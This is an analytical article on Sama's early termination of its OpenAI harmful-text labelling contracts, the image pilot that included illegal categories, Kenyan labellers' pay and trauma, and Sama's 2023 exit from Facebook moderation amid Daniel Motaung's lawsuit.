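# Sama's early termination of its OpenAI contracts and its exit from content moderation

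## Sama and its work for OpenAI and Facebook

Sama was an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, with most of its workforce in East Africa. Its staff labelled data for companies that build artificial intelligence, and from 2019 to 2023 some staff in Nairobi, Kenya, also moderated Facebook posts. In early 2022 Sama ended its contracts with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, about eight months early, after a pilot project to collect images came to include illegal categories. In January 2023 it announced that it would stop all content moderation. Billy Perrigo (2023) reported both decisions in TIME magazine, and most public knowledge of the OpenAI work comes from the internal documents and interviews behind his article.

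Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource. She wanted to practise what she called impact sourcing, which meant giving outsourced digital work to people from poor communities who had little chance of a formal job. *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), by Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, recounts that she thought dignified work at a living wage would reduce poverty more than aid programmes would. By early 2021 the company had become for-profit and shortened its name, but it kept its mission and advertised an "ethical AI" supply chain. It held B Corp certification, a private label for companies that meet social and environmental standards, and claimed to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Its clients included Google, Microsoft, Walmart, Ford and eBay. Foxglove's *Sama's response to TIME's exposé on Facebook moderators* (2022), a hostile commentary from a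 London legal organisation, credited this reputation with helping Sama raise $70 million from investors.

Muldoon and colleagues interviewed workers at three of Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023 and heard of low wages, insecure contracts, harassment and strict discipline. The researchers belonged to Fairwork, an Oxford project that scores employers out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama, which had invited the assessment, scored zero at first and five after promising 24 changes. In a second round, Fairwork (2025) gave it three, after finding too little evidence that it had kept seven of those promises. By then Sama had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Both rounds took place after the moderation work had ended, so the scores reflect Sama's general record as an employer and are only indirect evidence about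 the two contracts at issue here.

Sama's main business was data annotation, or labelling, which means tagging text, images or video so that developers can use them to train or test a machine-learning model. For example, an annotator might outline every pedestrian in a street scene for a maker of self-driving cars, and the client receives a dataset. Content moderation means reviewing users' posts and deciding whether to remove them for breaking the law or a platform's rules. Sama labelled text for OpenAI and counted this work as natural language processing (NLP), but its subject matter was much closer to that of content moderation than to street scenes.

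### Why OpenAI wanted labelled harmful text

GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. There was too much text to clean by hand, so OpenAI turned to classifiers, which social media companies already used. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort new material into categories, such as harmful and harmless.

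*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a model to detect undesired content. The team chose five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and graded them by severity, using labels such as S3 for sexual content involving minors and V2 for extremely graphic violence. Annotators then labelled passages according to written instructions. Loose instructions produced inconsistent labels, which are harder for a model to learn from, so the team held regular sessions on borderline cases and had its own auditors check samples of the annotators' work. The team used the labelled passages to train a small GPT model to estimate how likely a new passage was to belong to each of eight categories and subcategories.

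Developers can use a classifier of this kind to remove harmful passages from a dataset before training a language model on it. They can also run the classifier on users' messages and the model's replies, and block harmful text before anyone sees it.

The results show why OpenAI was willing to pay for labels. Markov and colleagues scored their classifiers on both catching harmful passages and avoiding false alarms, with 1 as the maximum. On self-harm, a version trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised that only to 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled passages from the real traffic of OpenAI's customers raised the score to 0.621.

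Harmful passages are rare in ordinary traffic, and only 3.4% of randomly chosen samples received any harmful label. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next, favouring passages that are probably harmful or hard to classify. About 40% of the passages chosen this way were harmful. This makes efficient use of a labelling budget, but it exposes annotators to harmful passages about twelve times as often as random sampling would.

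It is uncertain how much of this describes Sama's own assignment, because Markov and colleagues thank "data workers" and refer to OpenAI's "data vendors" without naming any. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees had contributed to a detection tool that OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT, and to removing toxic text from training data. At least some of Sama's passages seem to have come from the open web rather than from customers, since a search traced one to an erotica site. OpenAI released its classifier to developers as a free service on 10 August 2022 (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* later introduced a successor, built on GPT-4o, that handles images as well as text.

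### The text contracts of late 2021

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label textual descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers worked in three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI began sending text in November 2021. Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022, eight months before the work was due to finish.

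Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the workers were agents, the most junior grade of labeller. According to three employees, agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then about $170, plus commission for accuracy and speed and a monthly bonus of around $70 for handling explicit material. Perrigo calculated that an agent took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 if they beat every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the statutory minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour before tax.

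Sama gave figures for both pay and workload that differ from Perrigo's. The table compares the two sets and includes amounts per shift and per passage calculated from them.

| | Perrigo | Sama's spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home wage per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Take-home wage per nine-hour shift | $11.88 to $18 | $13.14 to $33.66 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
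| Average time per passage | about 2 to 4 minutes | nearly 8 minutes |

The two accounts of pay differ by only 14 cents an hour at the bottom of the scale, where most of the workers were. They differ mainly at the top, and Sama declined to say which jobs paid anything near $3.74. The accounts differ much more on workload. Three employees gave the higher range and a company spokesperson gave the lower number, and no published document shows which is correct. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so a quota of 250 would have meant at least 25,000 words of abuse, hatred or violence in a day. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets.

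For a nine-hour shift at the contract rate, OpenAI owed Sama $112.50. An agent at the bottom of Perrigo's range took home $11.88 of that, a little over a tenth. The other $100.62 included the agent's tax, and Sama said the rate also had to cover infrastructure, salaries and benefits, including those of the project's quality analysts and team leaders. Sama has not published a breakdown, so its profit margin is unknown.

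At the same rate of $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. If OpenAI paid that rate for every member of the teams, the money would have covered about ten weeks of full-time work for three dozen people. Either the text was meant to arrive intermittently over the year, or many of the workers' hours went unbilled.

All four employees Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental harm. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality committed in front of a child, and called the work "torture". The employees were entitled to see wellness counsellors, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said Sama had offered them only group sessions. Sama called this "incorrect" and said individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time. In a statement to the news site Quartz, which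 BigDATAwire also reported, the company listed meditation, prayer, nursing and full meals among its services. It also said a comparable US wage would be $30 to $45 an hour.

OpenAI replied that pay and mental health support were Sama's responsibility. Its "previous understanding" was that workers had one-to-one counselling, could refuse any task without penalty and had a limit on their exposure to explicit content. Markov and colleagues similarly write that, at their vendors, counsellors vet the annotators, who learn of the risks before they agree to the work and may leave it at any point. Four anonymous witnesses out of some three dozen are too few to establish how common the harm was. But OpenAI's statement describes only what it believed Sama was providing, and does not indicate that anyone from OpenAI had checked.

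### The Facebook contract and TIME's investigation

Sama's moderation work for Facebook was older and much bigger than its work for OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced that it would create moderation jobs in Nairobi for more than 200 young Africans, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry (2024), a project in which data workers research their own industry. Sama had recently won a contract to moderate Facebook for all of sub-Saharan Africa. Perrigo later valued the Facebook contract at $3.9 million, nearly twenty times the sum agreed with OpenAI. Sama did not mention Facebook as a client on its website.

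On 14 February 2022 TIME published *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022), the investigation that made Sama's work for Facebook widely known. It drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and on hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. Nearly 200 people worked in the Nairobi office, in at least 11 African languages. Two of them had answered advertisements for "call center agents", and several said nobody had warned them what they would be watching. The material included murders, rapes, suicides and the sexual abuse of children.

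Moderators had about 50 seconds to decide on each item, however long the video, and had to be right at least 84% of the time. At that pace, a moderator would make 576 decisions in eight hours logged into Facebook's software. A spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that it asked contractors to let moderators take as much time as they needed. Sama did not answer questions about its targets.

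Moderators from Kenya took home about $1.46 an hour, and those from abroad, who received a relocation bonus, took home about $2.20. Sama replied that it paid moderators three times the Kenyan minimum wage. A 2021 study by three MIT researchers put average pay at Sama, including benefits, at about two and a half times that minimum. These claims are consistent with Perrigo's figures because the minimum was very low. Janah had defended the company's pay in 2018 by saying that much higher wages "would distort local labor markets". Workers said their pay covered basic living costs but left them nothing to save.

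Perrigo knew of at least two moderators who had resigned after being diagnosed with mental illness, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Many others described trauma but could not afford to see a doctor for a diagnosis. A former counsellor said managers regularly refused counsellors' requests for moderators to have breaks, because of the effect on productivity. Wabe, a former moderator, later told Coda Story that dozens of his colleagues at Sama had PTSD. Sama said it had improved its mental health provision after staff raised concerns in 2019.

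The article also uncovered a labour dispute. In July 2019 more than 100 moderators joined a group led by Daniel Motaung, a South African colleague, and petitioned for double pay, threatening to strike. Two executives flew in from San Francisco, and several workers said that one of them pressed staff in individual meetings to withdraw their names or lose their jobs. The petition collapsed. In August Sama dismissed Motaung, who was preparing papers to register a union. It accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues and of putting the relationship with Facebook "at great risk". He denied the bullying, and in 2022 he sued Sama and Meta. Sama maintained that there had never been a strike, which is true because the workers backed down before their deadline, but this does not address the allegation that the company broke up an attempt to organise one.

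Two days after publication, Sama posted a rebuttal, "What TIME got wrong", defending its pay and saying that moderators worked no more than 37.4 hours a week. Moderators told TIME that this figure counted only the hours when they were logged in and viewing content. Their contracts allowed up to 45 hours a week. A foreign moderator's hourly wage of $2.20 is based on a 45-hour week, and the same monthly pay spread over 37.4 hours a week comes to about $2.65 an hour.

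On 1 March 2022 Sama told its Facebook moderators that each of them would receive another 20,000 shillings a month, a rise of 30% to 50%. The lowest-paid would now take home about $2.20 an hour instead of $1.50, and all would get a yearly bonus of one month's salary. The increase nearly equalled the basic salary of an agent on the OpenAI text project. Habel Kamau, a human resources director in Nairobi, told the staff that the rise did not result from the article and that Sama had paid for it by cutting budgets elsewhere, with no sign of extra money from Meta. The announcement came two weeks after the article, and Sama offered no evidence that it had planned the rise before the article appeared. Motaung welcomed the rise but called it too low. In 2019 the moderators had asked for their pay to be doubled.

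## How the OpenAI contracts ended in early 2022

In February 2022, about three months after it started labelling text for OpenAI, Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI as a trial. Within weeks it stopped the trial and gave notice on the text contracts as well. Sama told Perrigo that it ended the work because OpenAI's instructions had come to include illegal material. Employees on the text project said their managers had blamed TIME's article about the Facebook moderators.

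### The sequence of events

Most of the dates come from Perrigo's January 2023 article. *Incident 450* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, gives the same order of events but relies largely on the same reporting.

- February 2022, day unknown: Sama begins the image pilot.
- February 2022, day unknown: Sama delivers a sample batch of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI pays $787.50.
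- 14 February: TIME publishes its investigation of Sama's work for Facebook.
- 17 February: Wendy Gonzalez, Sama's chief executive, writes to senior executives on the messaging service Slack: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work."
- Late February: human resources staff tell the text labellers that their project is ending.
- March: Sama delivers its last labelled text, eight months early.

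The pilot was very small. OpenAI paid about 56 cents an image, but Sama probably billed by the hour, because the total equals exactly 63 hours at the $12.50 rate in the text contracts. That is seven nine-hour shifts, so a few people could have collected the images in two or three days. The pilot therefore had time to begin and go wrong before Gonzalez wrote her message.

Text labelling continued for some weeks after that message. In early March, an employee reading sexual material asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was unclear. The document containing her question has no reply.

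### The image categories and the law

Sama's billing document sorted the images by OpenAI's internal labels. C4 meant child sexual abuse, C3 meant other extreme sexual content (including sexual violence), and V3 meant graphic death, violence or serious injury. OpenAI said the batch also included C2, V2 and V1 images, which were presumably milder. OpenAI used a different scale for text.

OpenAI did not tell Perrigo what it wanted the images for. It said labelling harmful images was "a necessary step" in making its tools safer, and it mentioned "pretraining filters", which clean a dataset before training. In April 2022, two months after the pilot, OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2. The images were therefore most likely meant to help filter an image generator's training data. Perrigo found no apparent connection with ChatGPT.

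US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess C4 images, which show child sexual abuse, and it has no exception for a company that wants them to train a filter. Someone charged with possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court reasoned that an image is a permanent record of the abuse, that its circulation harms the child again, and that a market for images encourages more abuse. These reasons for strictness apply whatever the collector's purpose. Companies commonly block such images by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known ones, which does not require keeping a collection of their own.

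Since the offence depends on knowledge, it matters what each company knew about the batch and when.

### What Sama and OpenAI said about the pilot

The table sets out the two companies' statements to Perrigo, together with the billing document.

| Question | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agreement cover? | Collecting images, with no reference to illegal content | Work "to create safer AI systems" |
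| Did later instructions name illegal categories? | Yes, "some illegal categories", after work had begun | No direct answer; it spoke of a miscommunication |
| Did OpenAI want C4 images? | No direct answer | No, it "never intended" anyone to collect them |
| Did Sama deliver any? | Its billing document lists C4 images | At first yes, then it could not confirm this |
| Who approved the request? | Staff who bypassed the "proper channels" | No answer |
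| What did the company do next? | Ended the pilot, gave notice on all OpenAI work, dismissed staff and changed its vetting rules | Told Sama it did not want C4 images and left the content unopened |

Both companies' statements could be accurate, since Sama was describing the content of OpenAI's instructions and OpenAI was describing its own intentions. For example, OpenAI could have sent a guide defining every category on its scale, up to C4, and someone at Sama could have mistaken it for an order. OpenAI's account would be much harder to believe if the instructions asked for a certain number of images in each category. Neither company has published the instructions.

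Sama also never specified which illegal categories it meant. OpenAI's denial covers only C4, and it did not deny asking for C3 images.

OpenAI's two statements are difficult to reconcile. It first confirmed that it had received 1,400 images which "included, but were not limited to" C4 and five other categories. It later said that it had never opened or viewed the content, and so could not confirm whether any of it was C4. The first statement may only have repeated the labels on Sama's delivery, in which case those labels are the evidence that C4 images existed. They are fairly strong evidence, because a company has little reason to record falsely that it delivered illegal images, but a worker could have misjudged the age of someone pictured. Neither company told Perrigo what happened to the files.

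Sama's account is also incomplete. The company said that its East Africa team raised concerns "right away" and that it "immediately" ended the pilot. Yet Sama had already collected images that it classed as C4, and it delivered and billed for the batch. The published dates do not show whether some staff followed the new instructions before others objected, or whether the delivery went ahead after executives knew of the problem.

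Sama blamed its own employees for accepting the request, saying they had failed to vet it properly. After a review, it dismissed an unstated number of them and introduced new "sales vetting policies and guardrails". The word "sales" suggests that the fault lay with staff who dealt with clients, not with the labellers. Sama did not describe the new rules, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would have stopped the pilot. OpenAI said that it instructs its employees to avoid C4 material, but did not say who had written the instructions to Sama or whether it had investigated them.

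The companies disagree most clearly about how the matter ended. OpenAI said it corrected the miscommunication as soon as Sama raised it. Sama considered the episode serious enough to give up three text contracts that did not involve images. A Sama spokeswoman later attributed the cancellation to a dispute with OpenAI over a related project, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). It is unclear what the companies still disputed if OpenAI had agreed at once that it did not want the images.

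### Did bad publicity drive the decision?

Four Sama employees told Perrigo that managers gave TIME's Facebook investigation as the reason for ending the OpenAI work. One labeller also recalled human resources staff saying that Sama did not want to expose its employees to such content again. In these accounts, neither managers nor human resources staff mentioned illegal images, though managers may have preferred not to discuss those with a large group of staff.

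The employees' testimony is good evidence of what managers told them, but weaker evidence of why executives in San Francisco made the decision. The managers may not have known the reason, and blaming journalists would have been convenient.

Internal messages show that the article was hurting the business. Executives were dealing with worried clients, including zeroG, a Lufthansa subsidiary. At zeroG's request, Sama removed evidence of the relationship from its website, but zeroG later ended its business with Sama anyway. Three days after the article was published, Gonzalez announced that Sama would wind down the OpenAI work. The sentence Perrigo quotes from her message gives no reason.

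The article appeared only three days before 17 February, but the image pilot had also begun that month. If the pilot caused the decision, then Sama started the pilot, received the new instructions, heard its staff's objections and decided to leave, all between 1 and 17 February. The date of the East Africa team's complaint is missing. If the team complained before 14 February, Sama had a reason to leave before the article appeared. If it complained between 14 and 17 February, executives heard the complaint during a public relations crisis, when they had strong reason to avoid a second scandal. In that case the pilot and the article could both have contributed, and Sama's account would be true but incomplete.

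Publicity alone does not easily explain why Sama dropped OpenAI rather than Facebook. The article was about Facebook, and Sama went on moderating for Facebook for another year. Its Facebook moderators continued to watch killings and sexual violence, which counts against the explanation that human resources staff gave. Sama's reasons may have been partly financial. OpenAI said that its contracts had been worth "about $150,000 over the course of the partnership", compared with the $200,000 originally agreed. Sama had earned three-quarters of the money in the first five months, so it gave up only about $50,000 for the remaining eight, plus any future business with OpenAI. Leaving Facebook would have meant losing a far larger contract.

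OpenAI has given another account that doesn't mention the images. According to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama then replied that it was leaving content moderation. The spokesperson gave no dates, and Sama did not respond to TheWrap. If this exchange took place in February 2022, it would support the publicity explanation, since such an article would naturally lead a client to ask about working conditions. But Sama did not announce its departure from content moderation until January 2023, and the exchange may well date from then, long after the OpenAI contracts had ended.

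Sama's explanation also changed. In July 2023 it told The Wall Street Journal about the dispute. Three weeks later a spokesperson said that Sama had cancelled "to focus on our core competency of computer vision data annotation solutions" (Rowe, 2023, *'It's destroyed me completely'*, the Guardian). Computer vision annotation means labelling images and video. In January 2023 Sama had given almost the same reason for its wider withdrawal from content moderation. This is a weak explanation for the February 2022 cancellation, because a change of strategy would not require Sama to abandon one small client within weeks while keeping about 200 Facebook moderators at work.

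In May 2024, Sama told Kenya's Standard newspaper that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI", in answer to questions about former ChatGPT workers (Wangari, 2024, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). This is accurate for the image pilot but misleading for the workers' own project, because they had labelled text under paid contracts for five months and OpenAI had used the results.

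### What happened to the labellers

After the cancellation, the labellers no longer had to label the material, but some lost their jobs. One of those present said that when human resources staff announced the decision, the workers replied that the project was "a way to provide for our families". Sama moved most of the labellers to other work that paid less and did not carry the monthly bonus for explicit content. That bonus had made up 29% of an agent's combined basic salary and bonus.

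Nobody has published how many workers lost their jobs, and reports differ on the size of the team. Perrigo counted about three dozen workers, while Rowe gives 51. Rowe also reports that the workers said they had reviewed "some images" as well as text, but it is not clear whether any of them took part in the image pilot.

Alex Kairu, who had labelled violent text, accepted a job labelling pictures of cars immediately after the project ended. His mental health was getting worse, and he told Rowe he wished someone had followed up to ask how he was. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst who had worked on sexual content, told The Wall Street Journal that the texts had made him withdraw from his wife and stepdaughter, and that both had left him. Reassignment gave workers an income and easier material, but the accounts mention no check on their health when the project closed.

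A Sama spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company's leadership had been unaware of the project's psychological impact on workers. This is hard to reconcile with the February 2022 statement to staff that Sama wanted to protect them from such content. The company had also been paying a bonus because the material was explicit, so it knew what workers were reading, though it may not have known how badly particular people were affected.

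### The petition to parliament

On 11 July 2023 four former members of the project petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate. They were Kairu, Okinyi and two team leaders, Richard Mathenge and Bill Mulinya. Their lawyer was Mercy Mutemi, and Foxglove supported them. Such a petition is a request for legislators to act and cannot itself win compensation. The four had not sued either company at the time, according to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*.

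The petitioners said that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts which did not properly describe the job. Musau (2023), in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, lists their requests. They asked parliament to:

- investigate conditions at Sama and at other companies in Kenya that do such work for foreign technology firms;
- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected the workers;
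- seek the withdrawal of licences from companies that exploit young Kenyans;
- regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and give outsourced workers more protection under the Employment Act;
- recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard.

Most of these requests concern the outsourcing system as a whole. The petitioners also alleged that the OpenAI contract had stopped abruptly, that Sama had sent them home although they were already seriously ill, and that they had not received all the money due to them. The Sama spokesperson who spoke to Rowe replied that the company had given employees "full notice" that it was leaving the project and had offered them the chance to join another.

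Staff heard the news in late February and the last delivery was in March, so they had at most about five weeks' warning, which would feel abrupt to someone who expected the work to last until November. However, The Wall Street Journal found that Kairu, Okinyi and Mulinya all moved to other work at Sama and stayed until the end of 2022. The claim that Sama sent workers home in early 2022 is therefore untrue of at least three of the four petitioners, though it may be true of colleagues whom the company did not reassign. Sama's reply addresses notice that a project was closing, but does not show what notice or final pay the dismissed workers received.

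The petition's claim that the workers had no psychosocial support throughout the contract is also overstated, because Okinyi and Mathenge both described a counselling service in interviews. They complained about its quality. Okinyi said that counsellors asked basic questions, such as how his day had been, and Mathenge doubted that the counsellor he saw was qualified. Sama defended the service again to Rowe and added that medical benefits covered psychiatrists.

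OpenAI acknowledged that the work was "challenging" and called the workers' efforts "immensely valuable". In its statement, reported in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, it added that annotation should be done "humanely and willingly" and that it shared its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. It did not respond to the allegations of illness and missing support.

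Cori Crider, a director of Foxglove, told Rowe that she did not expect the government to answer soon, and the Ministry of Labour declined to comment. Ten months later Wangari reported no outcome. By then Musa Nyandusi, the ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, had conceded that the government had found "some loopholes" in its workplace safety policy.

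## Why Sama left content moderation in January 2023

After dropping OpenAI, Sama kept moderating Facebook posts for another year. On 10 January 2023 it told its staff in Nairobi that it would stop that work too, and said it wanted to concentrate on computer vision annotation. Foxglove, which was supporting Daniel Motaung's lawsuit against Sama and Meta, said that Meta had dropped Sama because moderators were organising.

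### The announcement

Sama said it would stop all content moderation and natural language processing work in March 2023. In a statement to TIME, it said it aimed to be "the number one provider of computer vision data annotation". It said it had "branched out into other adjacent technologies", but that "the current economic climate" now required a more streamlined business. Sama did not mention Motaung's lawsuit or any harm to moderators in the statement.

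Sama was keeping Meta as a client. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* (2023) reproduces a Financial Times report that Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data. About 1,500 Sama employees would continue that work, which included positioning animations such as bunny ears in augmented reality filters. The moderation contract was smaller, and TIME found in internal Sama documents that it was worth $3.9 million in 2022. Both companies declined to comment on that figure.

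Sama said that about 3% of its staff would lose their jobs, most of them in Nairobi. News reports put this at about 200 people, but Foxglove's *The Facebook-Sama layoffs* (2023) counted 260 moderators. Neither number fits the percentage well. Two hundred people would be 3% of about 6,700 staff, but chief executive Wendy Gonzalez put Sama's workforce at "over 3,000" in Axios' *Sama's wins and losses training AI in Africa* (2023), published that October, after a year in which the company had added jobs. On her figure, 200 job losses would be more like 6% of the workforce.

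Everyone affected would receive severance pay, and moderators would also have "well-being support" for 12 months after leaving, according to Hypertext's *Sama quits the content moderation game, fires 3% of staff*. Sama's termination notices later specified 15 days' salary for each year of service, one extra month's salary, pay for unused leave and a flight home for foreign staff. Foreign moderators needed work permits to remain in Kenya, so many of them risked losing their right to stay as well as their income.

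Sama also invited dismissed staff to apply for other vacancies. On a web page first published in 2022 and updated after the exit, Sama (2022) wrote that "many" former moderators had moved to other roles, but it has not published the number. In court, however, it said that it had no plans to hire more annotators and that annotation required different qualifications.

### Motaung's petition against Sama and Meta

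Motaung joined Sama on 13 March 2019 and lost his job that August, after leading the moderators' demand for double pay. In April 2022, *Former employee sues Meta & Sama for alleged poor work conditions* (Njanja, 2022) reported that his lawyers had sent Meta and Sama 12 demands about working conditions and threatened to sue. On 10 May he petitioned Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court against Sama's Kenyan subsidiary and two Meta companies, on behalf of himself and all current and former Facebook moderators engaged by Sama.

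He asked the court to declare that the companies had violated rights under 15 articles of Kenya's constitution. Context reported that his allegations included irregular pay, inadequate mental health support, obstruction of union activity and violations of privacy and dignity. He also accused the companies of human trafficking and forced labour. Legalbrief's *Ex-Facebook moderator files lawsuit over Kenyan ordeal* (2022) cites his sworn statement that nobody told him during recruitment that he would be working for Facebook. He argued that Sama had brought people from poorer parts of Africa to Nairobi, where they had no choice but to stay in the job.

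Motaung's contract was with Sama, but he said Meta was his true employer because it supplied the tools, assigned the work and supervised it. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court summarised these reasons in *Ruling Petition No. E071 of 2022* (2023). If the court agreed with him, Meta would share responsibility for how Sama had treated him.

Sama filed its defence on 16 May 2022. Kenya's Court of Appeal lists the grounds in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). Sama argued that Motaung could not bring the case because he was a foreigner living outside Kenya, that he could not sue on behalf of people he had not named, that his dismissal was lawful, and that the court had no power over Meta, a foreign corporation. The Star's *Meta denies African moderator firm exit poses risk* (2023) reports that Sama publicly called his accusations "both disappointing and inaccurate"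 and pointed to its competitive wages and "robust" wellness programme.

Two weeks later Meta asked the court to dismiss the case against it, saying that it did not reside or trade in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to it, and that it had no contract with Motaung. Motaung replied that Meta earned advertising revenue and paid taxes in Kenya, and that the alleged violations had taken place in Nairobi. These arguments concerned whether the court could hear a claim against Meta, not whether Sama had punished Motaung for organising.

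In late June, lawyers for both companies asked the judge to stop Motaung from speaking publicly about the case. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they argued that his interviews could prejudice the case. The judge declined to impose an immediate ban but said the lawyers could bring contempt proceedings if they had evidence.

When Sama announced its exit, the court had not yet heard the substance of Motaung's claims. A judge was due to rule on 6 February on whether the case against Meta could continue. Meta also faced a second Kenyan lawsuit, filed in December 2022, which accused it of letting violent posts spread during the civil war in Ethiopia, a country Sama's Nairobi moderators covered. Leaving moderation could not end Motaung's case, because it concerned his treatment in 2019, but it would reduce Sama's exposure to similar claims in future.

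### The economic climate and the change of strategy

Sama has published no accounts for its moderation business, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was losing money, but the work had become more expensive. Sama raised moderators' pay in March 2022 and said it had funded the rise itself. For 200 moderators, the rise came to 48 million shillings a year, or roughly $400,000. That would have equalled about a tenth of the value of the Meta contract, not counting the new yearly bonus.

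Sama also closed its NLP business, which had nothing to do with the Facebook moderators. This supports its claim that it was changing strategy, but it is not known how much NLP work Sama still had by January 2023, after dropping OpenAI. Gonzalez told Axios that she preferred computer vision because the technology was less mature than language processing and depended more on human judgement. She said an autonomous vehicle has to recognise pedestrians every time, and that stopping four times out of five is not good enough. If she is right, makers of such vehicles will keep paying for careful human labelling.

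A change of strategy may also be a response to bad publicity. The outsourcing company Cognizant left Facebook moderation in 2019 after two investigations into conditions at its sites. Cognizant said some of the work was "not in line with our strategic vision", according to The Verge's *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations*. Sama used much the same language eleven months after TIME's investigation.

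Sama gave a longer timetable a week after the announcement, telling Perrigo in a statement that it had "spent the past year working with clients to transition those engagements". That would put the start of the withdrawal in about January or February 2022, when Sama was also ending its work for OpenAI. Motaung did not file his petition until May, so if the timetable is accurate, the petition cannot have been the original cause, although TIME's article of 14 February could have been.

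The moderators' own evidence gives some support for an early decision. They told the court that after Motaung sued, Sama left vacancies unfilled despite repeated requests for more staff. When contracts expired after September 2022, it offered only month-to-month extensions. The moderators considered this retaliation, but a company preparing to close a department would act the same way. One of them, Kiana Monique Arendse, said Sama had acknowledged in its evidence that it decided on the redundancies in 2022.

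Other evidence suggests that the withdrawal began later than Sama said. In March 2022 Sama raised moderators' pay, and in April it extended at least one moderator's contract for a year. Meta's new supplier still needed another month when Sama's moderators were first due to leave, on 28 February 2023, which is hard to explain if the companies had been arranging the change for a year. "Clients" may have meant mainly OpenAI and other NLP customers, since Sama told the court that Meta was its only moderation client.

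### Which company ended the Meta contract

The most detailed evidence comes from sworn statements by moderators and Sama. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court summarised these statements in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), after moderators challenged the redundancies.

| Party | Which company it says ended the contract | Evidence it has offered |
|---|---|---|
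| Sama | Sama | Its redundancy notices and an executive's sworn statement |
| Meta | Sama | A public statement that it respected "Sama's decision" |
| Foxglove | Meta | Workers' reports that the outsourcing company Majorel was taking over, and messages from recruiters |
| Moderators | Meta | Their recollection of the staff meeting, and Sama's notice to the labour office |

Mahlet Yilma Lemma, a moderator from Ethiopia, swore that Sama told staff at the meeting on 10 January that Meta had refused to renew the contract. Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice-president, swore that nobody had said this. In the redundancy notice Lemma later received, Sama wrote that it would not be renewing its contract with Meta, which supports Alwala's account.

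But another moderator, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, said that Sama told the Nairobi labour office, in a notice also dated 10 January, that it had lost its service contracts. This is the best evidence that Meta made the decision, because Sama wrote the notice before anyone had sued over the redundancies. It is not conclusive, since a manager could have loosely described contracts as lost when Sama had chosen not to renew them. Gebrekidan swore her statement 12 days after Alwala's, so Alwala's evidence contains no reply to it.

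Sama also gave two reasons for moving the moderators' last day from 28 February to 31 March. It told staff that the extra month would give them time to prepare. Alwala later swore that Meta had asked for the extension so that its new supplier could finish setting up. Gebrekidan added that Sama and Meta were already discussing the "ramp of the new vendors" on 13 January, three days after the announcement. These accounts show that the two companies coordinated the handover and that Sama's explanation to staff was incomplete. They don't show which company first wanted to end the contract, because Meta would have needed a new supplier either way.

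Sama and Meta both say that Sama chose to leave, but both had reasons to prefer this account. Meta was being sued for anti-union activity and would not have wanted to appear to punish moderators by cancelling their contract. Sama depended on Meta for the work of 1,500 other employees and had little to gain by contradicting it in public. A company also looks stronger to investors if it leaves a business by choice. The contract and the companies' correspondence about its renewal could show whether Sama chose to leave, but neither company has published them.

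### Foxglove's explanation

On the day of the announcement, Foxglove's Cori Crider accused Meta of ending the contract "just as Facebook moderators were organizing for better conditions". She told TIME that Meta was hiding behind a different supplier because it was in legal trouble. Citing workers in touch with Foxglove, she said the supplier was Majorel, a Luxembourg company, and that its base pay looked to be about half of Sama's. Neither Meta nor Majorel answered TIME's questions about this.

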